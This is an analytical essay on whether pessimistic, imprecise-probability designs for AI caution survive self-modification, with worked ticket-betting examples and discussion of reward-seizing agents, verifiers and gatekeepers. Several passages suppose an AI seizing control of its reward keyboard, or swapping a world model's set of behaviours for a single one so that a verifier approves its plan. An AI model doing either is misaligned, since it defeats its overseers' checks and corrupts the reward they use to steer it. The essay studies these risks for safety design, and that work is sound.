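Ordinary training could produce a precise system without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a system by offering it tickets on H at random prices. H is true in 60% of the training episodes, and nothing in an episode indicates whether H is true. If training succeeds in maximizing average profit, the system will buy at any price below 0.6, whatever the developers believe about H. If they instead scored it by its worst average profit over mixes of episodes in which H is true between 10% and 80% of the time, successful training would produce a system that buys only below 0.1.

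## Would caution that rests on imprecision survive self-improvement?

A system that buys tickets on H only at prices below 0.1 is cautious, because it loses little even if H is very unlikely. Some AI researchers want powerful systems to be cautious about everything they do, and propose designs that make them cautious by using a set of models of the world instead of a single best guess. If such a system can redesign itself, its caution may last only as long as it keeps the set.

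### An agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with a probability for each model on a possibly infinite list and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This is Gamma-maximin, except that the agent builds a new set of models at each step from one precise distribution.

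Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so the agent can hand a choice to a mentor, who may be a human. It defers when its own worst-case value is zero, or when the mentor's value, under a model of the mentor drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, exceeds that worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads earns 1, tails earns ½ and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

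They also suggest, informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose operators type the agent's rewards at a keyboard. The agent gives 60% to a model on which its reward is whatever number someone enters, and 35% to a model on which its reward measures how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model, while doing its job earns 0.5 under both. An agent that maximizes expected reward seizes the keyboard, which is worth at least 0.6. With β at 90%, the pessimistic agent's set includes both models, so it does its job.

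Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The agent's list includes a copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. Until then, no evidence can tell the copy from the original, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy in its set and avoids E. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. If w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's weight relative to it, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

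1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that w could become much larger if the mentor made all the choices for a while first. The result also assumes that the true model is on the list and that a program within certain limits of time and memory can recognize E.

The theorems assume that the agent keeps using this rule. But if rewriting itself counts as an action in the agent's history, the first rewrite is an unprecedented event, and the agent would probably leave it to the mentor. This gives little protection with a self-improving system, which rewrites itself routinely and would soon have a precedent. The theorem would still cover the narrower event of a rewrite that drops the pessimism, if a program within the limits could recognize such a rewrite. That may be very hard if the new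 code is complicated.

### When the agent's hypotheses run out

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI weighs a vast class of hypotheses, each given by a program. Some of these programs stop making predictions partway through, so AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, represented by a credal set of every way to spread the missing probability over possible futures. They value plans by the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility over that set.

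In one of their examples, action 1 earns an agent 1 per step and action 2 earns it 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. They calculate the values on the death reading, and similar arithmetic gives the values on the other readings.

| How the agent treats the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
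|---|---|---|
| As death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| As ignorance, where the lowest possible reward is 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| As ignorance, where the lowest possible reward is 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that plans for the worst avoids action 2 only if it thinks rewards can fall to zero. If the worst future it can conceive of still gives a reward of 1 per step, it takes the risk. Rescaling, which amounts to becoming precise, makes the agent even more willing to take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting the missing probability as imprecision does not by itself justify pessimism.

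They don't discuss self-modification, but their results bear on it. The worst-case value equals an ordinary expected utility if every history that breaks off gets the utility of its worst continuation. The agent therefore already has precise credences over a longer list of outcomes, and its pessimism is part of its utilities. A plan that is best by this standard stays best as the agent learns, except in cases with probability zero. So the agent would lose none of its caution by becoming an expected-utility maximizer, provided it kept those utilities. Soares thought caution should come from an agent's utilities.

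### A check outside the agent

Other designs put the set of models in a separate check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers equip an AI system with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't. Because people are too complicated to model exactly, the world model may give a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier then has to check the specification against all of them.

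Suppose the specification allows a delivery robot at most a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian. At its planned speed, the chance is 0.1% if she waits and 5% if she steps out. A precise model that gives her a 10% chance of stepping out puts the overall risk at 0.59%, so the plan passes. If the model includes both behaviors but assigns them no probabilities, the plan fails because the risk could be as high as 5%, and the robot has to slow down.

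The robot's own credences don't matter here. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the system, so a verifier could check a rewritten system as it did the original. The caution would survive any change in the system's credences as long as the verifier checked the new version before the change took effect. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system doesn't mention self-modification, but it requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which presumably includes changes the system makes to itself.

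The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

The set could also shrink inside the world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another system act only within agreed limits. He wanted guarantees that hold across a family of plausible starting conditions. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains his ideas and uses his nickname, recommends infra-Bayesianism for uncertainty that is hard to quantify. But AI models would help to write the world model, and proofs get easier as the set of behaviors they must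 cover gets smaller. An AI with the goal of getting its plan approved would therefore have a reason to replace the set with the single likeliest behavior. The safeguard is that human teams would audit the world model.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and puts more effort into tools for formal verification. The programme still aims to handle imprecise probabilistic models, but an outside check doesn't have to be imprecise. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a verifier that derives cautious upper bounds on the probability of harm from a single Bayesian distribution over theories.

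### Permission and inheritance

If the set of models is inside the agent and the agent's rule is permissive, the set offers little protection. Suppose the agent at the keyboard has a credal set that includes certainty in each of its two models, and chooses by E-admissibility. Seizing the keyboard is best under the keyboard model, so the rule permits it. The rule also permits the agent to become certain of that model, and once it is certain, it must seize the keyboard. If such an agent has always done its job, it has been cautious only by habit, and a single permitted choice could end that caution permanently without any new evidence.

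A Gamma-maximin agent can't make that choice, because seizing the keyboard might earn nothing. It may still build a precise successor that gives the keyboard model 30% and the satisfaction model 70%. Seizing the keyboard is then worth 0.3 to the successor, so it does the job, which is worth 0.5, as the builder would, and the builder loses nothing. But if the job were later worth only 0.2, the builder would go on working, since 0.2 is more than 0, while the successor would seize the keyboard, because it lacks the builder's worst-case reasoning.

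### A cautious buyer can be a reckless seller

An agent with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H expects only chances to buy the ticket on H, at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its least favorable prior is 0.1, so it builds a successor with that prior, which buys only at prices below 0.1. A test that offered only chances to buy could not distinguish this successor from an agent that kept the set of credences and applied Gamma-maximin to each offer.

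Then people start asking the successor to sell. Since it values the ticket at 0.1, it sells at every price t above 0.1, and if H has probability p, its expected profit is

∫ from 0.1 to 1 of (t − p) dt = 0.495 − 0.9p.

The agent that kept its set sells only above 0.8 and expects 0.18 − 0.2p.

| Agent | Offers | p = 0.1 | p = 0.45 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor with a prior of 0.1 | To buy | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
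| Agent that kept its set | To buy | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| Successor with a prior of 0.1 | To sell | 0.405 | 0.090 | −0.225 |
| Agent that kept its set | To sell | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

The successor's worst-case expected value is −0.225 per offer, compared with +0.02 for the agent that kept its set of priors. The successor does better if p is below 0.45, so a precise agent might well approve of it. But the builder wanted protection against the worst case, and it has given its successor the prior in its set that is least cautious about selling.

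The same reversal could happen to a system that runs an electricity grid. When the system buys generating capacity, the worst case is low demand, because the capacity would go to waste. If it adopts low demand as its prior and someone later lets it sell reserves, it will sell too many, because it will be certain that nobody will need them.

The successor's caution depends on how common each kind of offer is as well as on which kinds occur, so foreseeing the new kind isn't always enough to keep it cautious. Suppose the builder expects 5% of offers to be requests to sell. The least favorable prior is still 0.1, and a successor with that prior guarantees 0.025 per offer, about twice what the agent gets by judging each offer separately. If H is likely, the successor's gains from buying make up for its losses from selling. Once more than a quarter of the offers are requests to sell, the gains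 no longer cover the losses, and the successor's worst-case value is negative.

Lim and Park add that a least favorable prior depends even on which decision rules are available, whereas a Bayesian's own prior keeps her consistent in any decision problem. A builder that gives its successor a least favorable prior as a permanent belief is using that prior outside the decision problem it came from.

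### What a designer could do

A designer who gives an agent a permissive rule could also specify how it chooses between options that are tied or that it can't compare. For example, the agent might take the permitted option with the highest worst-case expected value. It would then do its job at the keyboard and refuse to become certain of the keyboard model. But this instruction is unstable in the same way as Gamma-maximin. If a fair coin decides which of Elga's bets the bookmaker offers, the agent would choose, by its own rule, to become one that accepts whichever bet is offered.

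If offers to buy and sell are equally likely, the agent's rule also requires it to drop an instruction to do nothing when in doubt, because a successor with a prior of 0.5 does better under every probability in the set. Under E-admissibility, the agent keeps only instructions that make it act as some prior in its set would, so the designer has to choose a prior.

The designer could instead have the agent include its choices about successors in its plan and judge every redesign by the worst case over its original set. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) supports this approach for agents with a single belief distribution. An agent that overlooks how a change will affect its later actions can perform arbitrarily badly. But if it foresees those effects, judges them by its present utilities and starts with an optimal policy, it will only switch to policies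 that are also optimal. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on the changes it makes, as does *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). An imprecise agent can meet this condition by always judging plans by the set it started with, as the updateless agent does.

The objection is that a plan has to anticipate the problems its successors will meet, and a plan that covers every possible problem guarantees very little. The ticket agent's guarantee of 0.125 per offer fell to about 0.054 when it was unsure of the mix of buying and selling. If every mix is possible, it might only ever be able to buy, and the guarantee falls to 0.005. Any cut-off for selling between about 0.63 and 0.97 then gives the same guarantee, so the rule hardly settles how to sell, and the designer again has to specify how the agent breaks ties.

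Guarding against everything also hurts performance when nothing goes wrong. In the mostly safe world that Aryal and colleagues tested, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 39 higher than that of a well-informed precise agent. Each of the precise agent's catastrophes added 1,000 to its regret, but because they were rare, avoiding them lowered regret by only about 15 per run on average, assuming no run had more than one. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

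Another option is to make staying unchanged the default, so that the agent changes itself only if every probability function in its set favors the change. Dropping the default would also be a change, so the same rule would usually prevent it. The default would stop the agent at the keyboard from becoming certain of the keyboard model. It would also stop the ticket agent from building the 0.1 successor if the agent's set included even one probability function on which it should expect mostly requests to sell.

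However, a single far-fetched model could then block a repair that every other model favors, and this would happen more often with a wider set. It is also unclear what counts as staying unchanged. A learning system changes with every observation, while an agent that hands its trading to another program hasn't altered itself, though the result may be the same as if it had. To prevent this, the default would have to cover everything the agent builds or delegates to, and it would then block much ordinary work.

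A default also governs only the agent's own choices. Developers who compare a cautious system with a bolder one in a mostly safe world will see caution hurt performance in nearly every run and help in very few. They may then retrain the system to be bolder, whatever it would have chosen.
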